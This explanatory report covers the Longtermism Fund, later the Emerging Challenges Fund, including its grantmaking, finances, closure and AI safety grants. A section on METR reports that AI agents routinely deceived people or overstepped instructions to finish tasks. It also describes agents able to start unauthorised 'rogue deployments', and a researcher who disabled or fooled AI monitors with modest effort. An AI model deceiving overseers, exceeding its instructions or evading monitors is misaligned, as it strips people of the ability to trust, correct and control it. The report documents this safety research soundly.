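# The Longtermism Fund (later the Emerging Challenges Fund) and its AI safety grants

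## What the fund was for, who ran it and how it chose grants

The Longtermism Fund let donors of any size support work on the risks from advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy opened it in August 2022, and it became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. The fund is now closing; Longview stopped taking donations in 2026 and planned one last grant round for late that year. Longview explains on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that its own strength lies in advising major donors.

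### The two organisations and the pooled fund

Giving What We Can encourages people to give more money away and to choose charities that do a lot of good per dollar. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill founded it in 2009. People know it mainly for its pledge to give at least 10% of one's income, which 11,152 people have taken, according to Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income*. It also runs the donation website where the fund collected its donations. The site offers a choice of charities and funds and takes no fee from donors or recipients.

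Longview works with much richer people. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, and Longview Philanthropy's *About* page describes a staff of grantmakers, most of them working on AI or nuclear weapons, and advisers who work with major donors. Longview charges these donors nothing because other supporters cover its running costs. Those who give more than $100,000 can use its private funds, whose reports go only to the donors. Anyone giving less who wanted Longview to place their money in AI safety had to use the fund.

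The fund pooled many people's donations, and grantmakers decided where the money should go. Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022) compares this to an actively managed investment fund, where savers let professionals pick the stocks. Unlike most individual donors, a grantmaker with pooled money can ask an organisation how much it needs, pay when the need arises and check afterwards how it spent the money.

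Giving What We Can thinks the comparison understates the value of charitable funds. Most of the funds it recommends charge no fee. It also argues that professional investors have little room to beat a random pick, because stock prices already reflect most of what investors know, whereas the best charity in a field may do at least ten times as much good as a typical one. The second argument holds only if grantmakers can identify the best charity, which is harder for AI or nuclear war than for malaria nets. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, concedes in *Evaluation report* (2023) that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative.

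### The 2022 launch

The organisers launched the fund with MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in mind. The book came out in the United States on 16 August 2022 and was due in Britain on 1 September (Giving What We Can, 2022). It argues for longtermism, the view that improving how the long-term future goes is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) published *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* five days before the American release. They expected longtermism to become much more mainstream, and wrote that the best way for many people to act on it was to change careers, but the simplest way for most was to donate.

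The fund would support work that reduced existential and catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide harm up to and including human extinction. It named misaligned AI, pandemics and nuclear war as the leading examples. It would also support work that promoted, improved or applied longtermist ideas.

To give donors a sense of what this meant, Townsend and colleagues listed four organisations that would probably have received grants had the fund paid out that day:

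- the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing and responding to pandemics;
- the Council on Strategic Risks, which tries to identify the nuclear weapons and policies most likely to cause escalation;
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research institute that wants to move AI development towards provably safe systems;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation.

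None of the four was obscure or new, and that was deliberate. The first round, in December 2022, funded two of them, CHAI and the Council on Strategic Risks, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and a research team at the think tank Rethink Priorities.

Townsend and colleagues hoped that "in the best case" the fund could grow like GiveWell, a charity evaluator that by 2022 was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had drawn on more than a hundred thousand individual donors. They thought the fund's early grants would often go to organisations that other large funders already supported, and that those funders might then give less. With more money, they thought, the fund could pay for its own research and find projects that nobody else would have backed.

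Organisations could not apply for grants. When a reader asked, the organisers said they would not take applications "at this stage" and would review the decision within the first year. Longview therefore had to learn of organisations through its staff, its advisers or another funder.

### Who did what, and the 2023 handover

Giving What We Can started the fund because it saw a need for an option that supported larger and more easily understood projects. It asked Longview to choose the grants because of Longview's reputation and because the two organisations wanted the same kind of fund. EA Funds, which runs several older donation funds, had earlier considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund" but, as Townsend understood it, dropped the plan for lack of staff time.

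For the first fifteen months, Giving What We Can took in the donations and wrote the launch announcement and public grant reports, while Longview did the research and picked the recipients. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the first of those reports, describes this division, and the August 2023 report repeats it. Longview's later summary of the partnership differs slightly in crediting Giving What We Can's research team with "input" into the grants.

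The arrangement became awkward in 2023, when Giving What We Can began assessing charity evaluators, rather than charities themselves, so that it could recommend the best evaluators to donors. Longview was an obvious candidate. When Giving What We Can asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they would consider relying on after a favourable review, six named Longview. But Giving What We Can had founded the Longview fund it would be reviewing, and had written the fund's reports.

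Townsend discloses this conflict of interest at the top of the review and describes the remedy. Partway through the review, Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications and Longview took full ownership. The fund changed its name as part of this separation. *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (Hoeijmakers, Townsend and colleagues, 2023) announced the new name on 27 November 2023, a day before it appeared on the website. Townsend acknowledges that the remedy was partial, since the people reviewing the fund had helped to create it.

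Townsend explained the handover but not the choice of name, and told donors that the fund's grantmaking would not materially change. The fund's stated purpose did change. In August 2023, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) still listed promoting longtermist ideas as half of the fund's scope. By April 2024, Giving What We Can listed only work that reduces existential and catastrophic risks, and later descriptions refer to "global security risks from emerging technologies". Little was lost in practice, since only one of the nine grants in the first two rounds came close to promoting longtermist ideas. It went to Rethink Priorities, whose team studied how to improve the long-term future and whether to invest in new longtermist causes.

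### From a longlist to a grant

Longview Philanthropy looked for good grants on behalf of all its donors, and the fund drew on those findings instead of running its own search. Longview's *Grantmaking* page describes the general process.

Longview first looks for fields where solving the problem would matter enormously, quick progress is possible and other funders give too little attention. It then identifies the parts of each field where more money would help most, and draws up a longlist of projects in those areas using suggestions from its own researchers and a network of outside experts.

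Longview investigates the most promising projects in two stages. In the first, staff work out what they would need to know before recommending a grant. They ask what its largest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, how competent the key people are, how the grant might fail or do harm, and what would happen if Longview recommended nothing. In the second, they try to answer these questions, agree a final budget and consider what concrete predictions they would make about the results. Longview recommends the grant if at least two members of the team then consider it exceptional.

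The fund's managers relied a good deal on outside advice, particularly on technical subjects. In a comment on the launch announcement, Nuño Sempere asked whether they had much background in AI or biosecurity, given how hard AI grants are to judge. The reply was that Longview would rely heavily on others with expertise in those two areas, including other funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the same field. Longview has since built up an AI team, and the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, one of the four fund managers when the fund closed, investigates AI grants.

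Townsend saw internal papers for some of the fund's grants and describes one of them without naming the recipient. Another funder had referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the people best qualified to address the question, and spoke to the project's previous funder. It also checked references for the people involved and made part of the money conditional on how the first year went. Not every investigation was this thorough. Forecasts were optional, and in at least one case Townsend found very little discussion of how large the grant should be.

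Longview made a rough, informal ranking of the projects that had passed and funded those at the top, while considering whether to save the money for later or pass the opportunity to another funder. It did not score grants on a common scale or set a fixed threshold for funding. Longview defended this by saying that it made few enough grants to compare them without a formal metric, and that using one would take time away from finding and assessing projects.

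The fund then applied its own rules. It set the size of each grant according to the money available and the recipient's needs. In some cases, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, Longview relied on its reading of another funder's evaluation. In the first round, the organisers also chose to spread the money across AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, because they thought even expert grantmakers could not say with confidence which of the three would make best use of the next dollar. They expected to keep doing this unless one cause proved clearly and persistently more cost-effective than the others.

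### The two tests and how they changed

Longview used two further tests to decide whether a grant suited the fund or Longview's wealthier clients. The first was legibility, meaning that donors without specialist knowledge had to be able to understand the public case for the grant. The second, the diverse funding test, was whether the recipient would gain from having many donors instead of one large funder. Longview's favourite example of the second comes from 2024, when it gave over half of that year's money to civil society groups invited to help draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Groups in that position need to show that they do not answer to a single interest, and a grant funded by many donors helps them do so.

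The fund used two tests from the start, but the rule for combining them changed. The 2022 announcement joined them with "and/or". Read literally, this meant that passing either test was enough, so an organisation whose work was hard to explain could qualify if it would benefit from broad support. The August 2023 grants report kept this wording. In its 2024 report, Longview Philanthropy wrote that it would "prefer to support" projects that passed both tests, although the accompanying text already said that grantees "must have" a compelling and transparent case. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy (2025) made the rule clearer by requiring a legible case and saying that grantees "often, though not always" pass the diverse funding test.

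So legibility, which had been one of two ways for a grant to qualify, became a requirement, while diverse funding became a common advantage. The change was probably smaller in practice, because Giving What We Can had published a plain-language reason for every grant since the first round.

The legibility requirement also changed. In 2022, the case for an organisation's cost-effectiveness had to be legible to "most donors interested in longtermism". In 2025, the case had to explain how the organisation's work would have an impact and appeal to "a wide range of donors". The later requirement covers a wider audience but is easier to meet, since one can explain how a project might reduce a risk without showing that it does so more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

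### The difference from the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2022, donors with the same concerns could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which EA Funds had run since 2017. The LTFF was aimed at people who knew the field and the effective altruism movement well, and its managers deliberately did not choose grants based on how easily the public could understand them. It took applications and mostly made small and medium grants to new projects and to individuals, such as early-career researchers. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. In *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*, the 2026 announcement that the LTFF too would close, one of its managers recalls that many of the most exciting grants were also legally complicated, for instance because the money went to individuals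 or companies. The Longtermism Fund was for newer donors who preferred to support established organisations, and its grants generally paid for a specific project or more staff. Caleb Parikh, who took part in discussions before the launch and later led the LTFF, welcomed the new fund as an option "less weird than LTFF".

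## Money raised and money paid out, 2022 to 2026

Between its launch and mid-2026, the fund granted more than $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors, according to the closing notice from Longview Philanthropy. This is about a tenth of what the LTFF has granted since 2017. The fund's public grant lists run to the end of 2024 and add up to $2.2 million.

### The rounds to the end of 2024

The table below gives the amounts by round. Giving What We Can sorted the first nine grants by cause. The split of the later grants is based on the short descriptions that Longview Philanthropy published with its 2024 report. The "mixed or general" column holds grants that span several causes or have no clear one.

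| Round | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear weapons | Mixed or general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $175,000 |
| August 2023 | $330,000 | $180,000 | $52,000 | – | $562,000 |
| Late 2023 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | – | $170,000 |
| 2024 | $733,000 | – | $210,000 | $350,000 | $1,293,000 |
| **All rounds to the end of 2024** | **$1,233,000** | **$290,000** | **$297,000** | **$380,000** | **$2,200,000** |
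| 2025 to mid-2026 (inferred) | | | | | about $1.3 million or more |

The late 2023 row covers three grants that Longview lists for 2023 but that were not in the August report: $100,000 to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, and $20,000 to Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute. They probably made up the round that Longview covered in a December 2023 report, which appears in a copy of the fund's old web page kept by the grant directory Granted AI.

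AI received 56% of the money in these rounds, or somewhat more including the AI part of the mixed grants. Its share was 40% in the first round and stayed between 56% and 59% after that. Biosecurity received about a third of the money in each of the first two rounds, but no grant went to biosecurity alone in 2024. The organisers had said that the first round's split was representative of how the fund might spread its money in future, but this did not hold for biosecurity.

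The last row of the table comes from subtraction. If the fund had granted $2.2 million by the end of 2024 and more than $3.5 million by the time it closed, it granted at least $1.3 million in between. The figure is approximate because Longview and its other donors paid for some of the same projects. Longview marks six of the grants from 2023 and 2024 as co-funded. Three match the amounts Giving What We Can announced in August 2023 as the fund's own, so the partners' money was probably additional. The other three (Blueprint Biosecurity, Brown and Oregon, and a 2024 grant to Pacific Forum) total $120,000 and have no earlier figures to check against. Even if partners paid nearly all of that, the fund itself would still have granted about $2.1 million by the end of 2024 and at least $1.4 million afterwards.

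### What the biosecurity, nuclear and general grants paid for

The fund's first biosecurity grant, $60,000 in December 2022, went to SecureBio, which is led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. According to Giving What We Can, the money was for research scientists, an air sanitisation trial and a new policy unit.

In August 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme received $100,000 for a workshop on how to discourage governments from developing biological weapons. Longview thought this was probably the programme's most promising unfunded work. The same round gave $80,000 towards the salary of a research director at the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, an epidemiology group. Governments and large foundations already funded the group, but generally only for direct research, so a small, flexible fund could help with administrative posts that were otherwise hard to fund.

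Blueprint Biosecurity received $50,000 for research on how much far-UVC light reduces transmission and how safe it is. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air and appears to be safe for people. Longview later credited the grant with helping to start Project AIR, a plan for developing the technology.

The nuclear grants were small until 2024. The Council on Strategic Risks received $15,000 in the first round for policy work and fellowships, then $210,000 in 2024 to promote forms of deterrence that do not rely on nuclear weapons. Between those two grants, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace received $52,000 for workshops in which experts would map the ways a conflict could escalate to nuclear war, estimate how likely each one was and look for ways to prevent it. Longview summarized the outcome in one line, saying that the risks of escalation are "highly uncertain".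 Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute received $20,000 for work on protecting nuclear decisions from bias.

Of the general grants, the $30,000 to Rethink Priorities in 2022 paid for researchers, fellows and research support. The $350,000 of mixed grants in 2024 went to three organizations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $150,000 to advise on biosecurity and AI policy, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service received $150,000 to place technical experts in government. Pacific Forum received $50,000 to convene "Track II" dialogues between the United States and China, in which participants do not officially represent their governments.

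### Where the money came from

The fund had raised just over $175,000 from 295 donors by 20 December 2022, an average of about $600 each, and it committed practically all of that to its first four grants. By August 2023 it had raised more than $750,000 from 598 donors and committed $737,000 of that in its first two grant rounds. The average per donor had doubled to about $1,250, so the fund had probably received some larger gifts.

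There is no published fundraising total for 2024, but the fund must have raised at least roughly another $1.4 million after August 2023 to grant $2.2 million by the end of 2024. For 2025, Longview reported $1.5 million in a post of 19 November, before December, when many people donate.

Part of this money came through the Risks and Resilience Fund, which Giving What We Can set up in November 2023 for donors who wanted a single default option for catastrophic risks. Townsend had found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or the Emerging Challenges Fund, so Giving What We Can planned to split the money equally between them. According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page, Longview's fund received about $422,000, £105,000 and €32,000 between January and October 2025, or some $600,000 at that year's exchange rates. More than half of it arrived in July. If Longview counted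 these transfers in its $1.5 million, they made up about two fifths of the total, and direct donors contributed about $900,000.

The donor counts are harder to reconcile. Longview Philanthropy wrote that 2,171 people contributed the $1.5 million "in 2025", yet the 2026 closing notice gives the number of donors since 2022 as "more than 2,000". Both can be true only if nearly everyone who had ever given also gave in 2025, or if Longview rounded the later figure down heavily. It seems more likely that 2,171 was the running total since the launch and that the post gave the wrong period for it. In that case, dividing the $1.5 million by 2,171 would not give the average gift. The $1.5 million cannot be a running total, because the fund had already granted far more than that by the end of 2024.

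On either reading, the fund did not come close to the GiveWell-like growth its organisers had hoped for. It ended with about one-fiftieth as many donors as GiveWell had in 2022.

### The 2025 grants and Longview's other money

The fund made six grants in 2025, which Longview's November post describes by type. Policy recipients worked on US and European governance of the most advanced AI systems, trained people for government jobs, and ran US-China discussions on AI and arms control. Research recipients evaluated what AI systems can do, how far AI could speed up the misuse of biology, and how rapid AI progress could affect society.

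Nearly all of these descriptions mention AI. Biological risk appears as something AI could make worse, and arms control appears alongside AI in the talks with China. The organisers chose to spread the first round across three causes, but three years later the fund had become largely an AI fund.

Longview directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025, counting its private funds and the donors it advised. The public fund took in $1.5 million, equal to about 3% of that amount. Longview also helped launch a $10 million nuclear grantmaking consortium that year, several times larger than the public fund.

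### How often donors heard about their money

Townsend and colleagues promised in August 2022 to make grants about once a quarter. When a reader asked about reports, Townsend replied that payout reports would come each quarter when the fund paid out, and added "likely bi-annually" in brackets. The first report, in December 2022, set out a plan to report about every six months.

The second took eight months. On 13 August 2023 a reader asked when the next round would be, and Townsend answered that the report was due the following week and would include an explanation of the delay. When it appeared, Giving What We Can apologised for being two months late and partly blamed delays in paying the grants. It promised to allow for such delays in future to meet the six-month target.

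Longview took over the reports in November 2023 and published one the next month. In early 2024 it still described two grant rounds a year as typical and expected the next between June and August. After that it moved to annual reports, so the fund had published five reports by the end of 2025 instead of the seven that the six-month schedule would have produced. The annual report for 2024 did follow up on each of the 2023 grants as well as announcing new ones. But people who gave early in a year could wait many months to learn where their money had gone, even though the fund advertised its ability to make grants within days.

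### The closure

In a November 2025 post, Longview invited people to donate towards grants in 2026. By 17 July 2026, it had put an undated notice on its website that the fund was closing.

The notice called the decision difficult. Longview attributed it to the attention that a public fund demands, which is consistent with the figures. The fund had to publish reports and justify each grant in terms the general public could follow. It also covered biosecurity, while all ten grantmakers Longview counted going into 2026 worked on AI or nuclear weapons. This work was for a fund whose money equaled about 3% of what Longview directed in a year. Longview says that reporting privately on its other funds also lets it support riskier or confidential projects.

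The fund stopped taking new donations at once. Longview promised that the final round would include any donation already in progress that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026, and Giving What We Can promised to contact people with recurring donations. Longview also planned to publish a final report before the end of the year, and in late November its website still described the report as planned. The final round will include at least the money that the Risks and Resilience Fund sent in March and June 2026 (about $128,000, £54,000 and €29,000), unless Longview has already spent some of it.

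### Where donors could go next

Longview pointed its donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, while noting that it had not evaluated the fund in depth. But that fund had always split its money between Longview's fund and the LTFF, both of which were closing.

The LTFF's managers had decided to step back. In *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*, one of them explains that AI safety had few other funders when the LTFF began in 2017, whereas several now run large grant programmes and others want to give away billions of dollars earned by employees of AI companies. The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable. When the LTFF closed, it had about $3.7 million left, roughly as much as Longview's fund had granted in total. The managers kept control of $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects. Much of it was to go through Lightcone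 Commons, a new platform on which several funders share evaluations and split the cost of grants. The other $0.9 million was to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds with a new team and a narrower focus on AI.

Both closures left Giving What We Can without a fund it could recommend for catastrophic risks, apart from its own. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* sets out what it will do with the money:

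- Donations received before October 2026 go to the final rounds of the two closing funds.
- For later donations, Giving What We Can first evaluates Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which is open to the public, and aims to have results by December 2026. A good result would probably earn that fund a share of the money from the last quarter of the year, but not all of it.
- Giving What We Can holds the rest until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027, and expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter.

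Giving What We Can wanted to evaluate several candidates in 2026, but only the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready out of the eight it approached. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in 2027, once it has made enough grants to judge. If no candidate passes, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to choose projects with help from outside experts.

For donors mainly concerned with AI, this means that money given from October 2026 may go unspent for several months. Giving What We Can argues that waiting is better than making a less informed choice. Donors who want to act sooner can use the Transformative AI Fund or the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge, another organisation that advises donors. Giving What We Can lists both on its website but has evaluated neither. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund remains closed to smaller donors,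 so they can no longer give to any Longview fund that supports AI safety.

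## The AI safety and AI governance grants

Until the end of 2023, all of the fund's AI money went to people who study or test AI systems. In 2024 the fund gave nothing to this technical work and $1,083,000 to policy work that dealt wholly or partly with AI, more than twice the $500,000 it had given to technical work in its first three rounds.

| Recipient | Round | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
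| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | December 2022 | $70,000 | Researchers and infrastructure |
| Harvard University | August 2023 | $110,000 | Research on how models work inside |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | August 2023 | $220,000 | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| FAR.AI | Late 2023 | $100,000 | Research on weaknesses in AI systems |
| Six European civil society groups | 2024 | $733,000 | Work on the EU's Code of Practice |
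| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2024 | $150,000 | Technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2024 | $150,000 | Advice on AI and biosecurity policy |
| Pacific Forum | 2024 | $50,000 | Unofficial US–China talks |

The first five rows concern AI alone. The fund's AI grants through the end of 2024 total $1.23 million, or $1.38 million including Horizon, much of whose work is on AI. The larger figure is 63% of all the fund's grants.

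### Technical research and testing

CHAI, at the University of California, Berkeley, does research that includes value learning, in which a system infers what people want, for instance from their behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down. In explaining the grant, Longview cited CHAI's record of training alignment researchers and building the field in universities, according to Giving What We Can. It expected the money to go to graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure for their work. Such a grant may take many years to produce results. Longview's 2024 follow-up covered only the grants it listed for 2023, so it does not include CHAI.

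The Harvard grant supported Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who work on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* gives the example of "Toy Models of Superposition", a project to which Wattenberg was a key contributor. A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the network by examining each neuron separately. The project used very small networks to study why this happens. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns, and this causes few errors as long as the features rarely occur together. Researchers who want to understand such a network have to separate the patterns first.

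Longview relied on excellent reviews of the two professors' earlier work. It expected the $110,000 to pay mainly for a computing cluster and for graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. The public case for the grant was that understanding AI systems is one of the more straightforward ways to make sure they are safe, though understanding a fault does not fix it. In a later summary, Longview said the work had "investigated LLMs' beliefs and guardrails".

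By then the professors had a much larger grant for similar work. Good Ventures' *Harvard University* records a two-year, $1 million award in January 2024, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for research on how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves. The fund's grant came about five months earlier and may have helped the group start sooner, but people outside the group could not easily tell which grant paid for a given finding.

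The largest technical grant went to ARC Evals, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2023, Giving What We Can explained the grant by describing a two-step plan for governing AI. Before a company releases a large new system, someone tests whether the system could do something catastrophic. If it could, the company must give strong guarantees that it won't. ARC Evals worked mainly on testing, and had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for certain dangerous capabilities before OpenAI and Anthropic released them.

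Longview cited this early progress and ARC Evals' plan for contributing to AI governance. The $220,000 was mainly for staff. ARC Evals needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months, so the fund could cover only a small part of its costs. Longview summarizes the result in one line as "automated AI evaluations".

ARC Evals, now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has gained far more access to the companies it examines. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies also gave it non-public information, including how they use these models themselves.

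METR studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

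The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

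METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models in the study needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very difficult to do the same.

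In the same months, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, reviewed part of Anthropic's own risk assessment, and released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations. At least one government unit uses Hawk.

This is broadly the same work that Longview backed in 2023, but ARC Evals tested individual models before release. METR now considers it much more promising, at least for risks from misalignment, to assess a whole company at regular intervals, because an agent that the company uses internally can do harm before any customer sees it.

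Of the fund's technical grants, the one to METR looks best in hindsight. Longview chose a young organisation that went on to do what it had said it would do, and much more. That reflects well on Longview's judgement, but the grant was only $220,000 towards a 2023 budget of millions, so it can explain little of what METR achieved three years later.

FAR.AI, which received $100,000 in late 2023, is a research incubator that tries out many ideas in AI safety and expands the most promising. *What's New at FAR.AI* reports that the organisation, founded in July 2022, had grown to 12 full-time staff, published 13 academic papers and ran a shared office for 40 people working on AI safety. One of its main research subjects was robustness, which included looking for weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go better than any human.

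The Go research showed that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a blind spot that a person can exploit. FAR.AI researchers and their colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat one leading program. The opponent let the program build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which the program failed to detect was in danger. A strong amateur then learned the tactic and beat the program with it. This flaw survived in a game with fixed rules and millions of practice matches, so developers have reason to expect similar flaws in systems that do less clearly defined tasks.

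Longview reported that FAR.AI "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI". The researchers had published their first attack in 2022, about a year before the grant, so the fund could only have paid for later work on the same topic.

FAR.AI has also outgrown the fund. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces a record of a $28.7 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in September 2025 for a larger research team, a governance team and related costs. Spread over the grant's three years, that is about $100,000 every four days.

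### How much the follow-ups prove

Longview Philanthropy says that when its staff check on a grant, they consider whether it made the world better, how it did compared with their expectations and whether they would make it again. The 2024 announcement summarized the answers for the 2023 grants in a few words each, with details in the full report.

A donor can learn from such a line that the work took place, which is useful because some grantees never do what they promised. To judge whether the work depended on the grant, a donor would also have to know how short of money the organisation was and what it would have dropped. Grants for a particular purchase are the easiest to trace. If Harvard had no computing cluster before the grant and bought one with it, the link is fairly clear. A contribution to METR's payroll is harder to trace because it is pooled with other donors' money.

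The eight one-line results in Longview Philanthropy's announcement also include no failures. Longview describes its approach as "hits-based giving", modelled on venture capital, in which investors expect many bets to fail and a few to make up for the losses. Eight successes out of eight would be unusual for such a portfolio, so either the fund made safer grants than this approach suggests, or the results describe activity more than effect. The second seems likelier, since a workshop or a paper counts as done whether or not it changes anything.

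Predictions would help here, because a donor who could compare a forecast with the outcome would learn more than from the outcome alone. Longview includes numerical forecasts in the recommendations it writes for major donors.

### The European Code of Practice

The fund gave the six European groups $733,000 under the heading "EU AI Act: Emergency Support", an average of about $122,000 each. This was more than it spent on all its technical AI grants together.

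The emergency arose from the timetable for drafting the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were to apply a year later. These duties are broad. For instance, the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify how to test a model or how much risk is too much. The Code supplies this detail. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show this in other ways. People who influenced the Code could therefore influence what the law would mean in practice.

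Independent experts wrote the text for the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The first draft appeared in November 2024, and stakeholders had about two weeks to comment on it. The research policy outlet Science|Business reported in its *HORIZON BLOG* that around 1,000 stakeholders would discuss this draft and that there would be four rounds of drafting until April 2025.

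AI companies could assign lawyers and policy staff to the task at once, but a small non-profit had to take people off other work or find money to hire. A funder with a months-long application round would have paid after much of the text was settled. The fund already had the money and took no applications, so it could pay sooner. Longview gave this speed as one of its reasons for using the fund, and it is a strong reason, because comments on a draft are of no use after the deadline.

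The fund's argument that having many donors would keep the groups independent is weaker than it first looks, because Longview alone decided who received the money. No single donor could threaten to withdraw the money if a group took an unwelcome position, but a group that hoped for another grant still had to please Longview.

Independence is also credible only if outsiders can find out who pays. Longview did not name the six groups in its announcement. One of them may be the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG's *Our funding* lists Giving What We Can USA among the organisations that support particular programmes, and Giving What We Can collected the fund's donations. This doesn't settle the question, because the payment might belong to the fund's 2025 grants or have come from another donor. If it did come from the fund, readers of that page can learn which organisation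 handled the money but not that Longview chose the recipient.

Some of the work might have gone ahead without Longview. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for Proposals* offered grants for work on putting the AI Act into practice, including compensation for time spent on a sub-committee of the Code. The fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use* describes its €4 million programme to hold companies to account under new and existing technology rules. But the fund focuses on social justice and fundamental rights, so a group concerned with catastrophic risk might have been a poor fit, and Longview may still have filled a gap.

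The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Companies document each model in a standard form, covering matters such as how they trained it and how much energy this took.
- **Copyright.** Companies adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They agree not to get around paywalls when they collect data from the web, and to respect machine-readable signals that tell their software to keep out.
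- **Safety and security.** This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The third chapter is the most relevant to the fund. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it would accept. It must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It reports its findings and safeguards to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market. It must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in independent outside evaluators.

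This is close to the two-step plan that Longview had cited for ARC Evals: a test for dangerous capabilities, followed by a duty to show that the danger is under control. Most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The grant record does not show how much of this text the six groups are responsible for. They were six of about a thousand participants, and the independent experts had the final say over each draft. Comparing the groups' written comments with the changes between drafts could give a better estimate, but even a close match would leave some doubt, because several participants often asked for the same thing.

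### The other policy grants

The other 2024 policy grants paid for advice and contacts, whose effects are even harder to observe. Horizon places technical experts in the US government, which has long struggled to recruit them. Longview did not split its grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, between AI and biosecurity.

Unofficial talks like Pacific Forum's can keep countries communicating when official relations are bad, but even good talks leave little public evidence. Other funders have since supported this work, including Founders Pledge, which lists a 2025 grant to Pacific Forum to launch a dialogue that also includes Russia. The continued interest suggests that people who follow this field closely think well of the organisation, though it does not show what the earlier talks achieved.

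### Why the money moved to policy, and the 2025 grants

A deadline explains much of the fund's move towards policy. The European grants made up 68% of its AI-related policy money in 2024, and that opportunity would have been gone a year later. Policy work was also easier to explain to non-specialist donors than research on overlapping patterns in neural networks.

The later grants to Harvard and FAR.AI suggest that technical groups needed a small public fund less by then. Longview's larger donors also had a new way to support AI work, the private Frontier AI Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* reports that this fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. That was seven times what the public fund had spent on all the grants in the table above.

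The fund supported research again in 2025, but this work was closer to policy. It included tests of AI systems and studies of their effects on biology and society, which governments can use to decide what to regulate. Longview Philanthropy's descriptions from November 2025 do not mention interpretability or the training of alignment researchers, which the fund had supported in its first two rounds.

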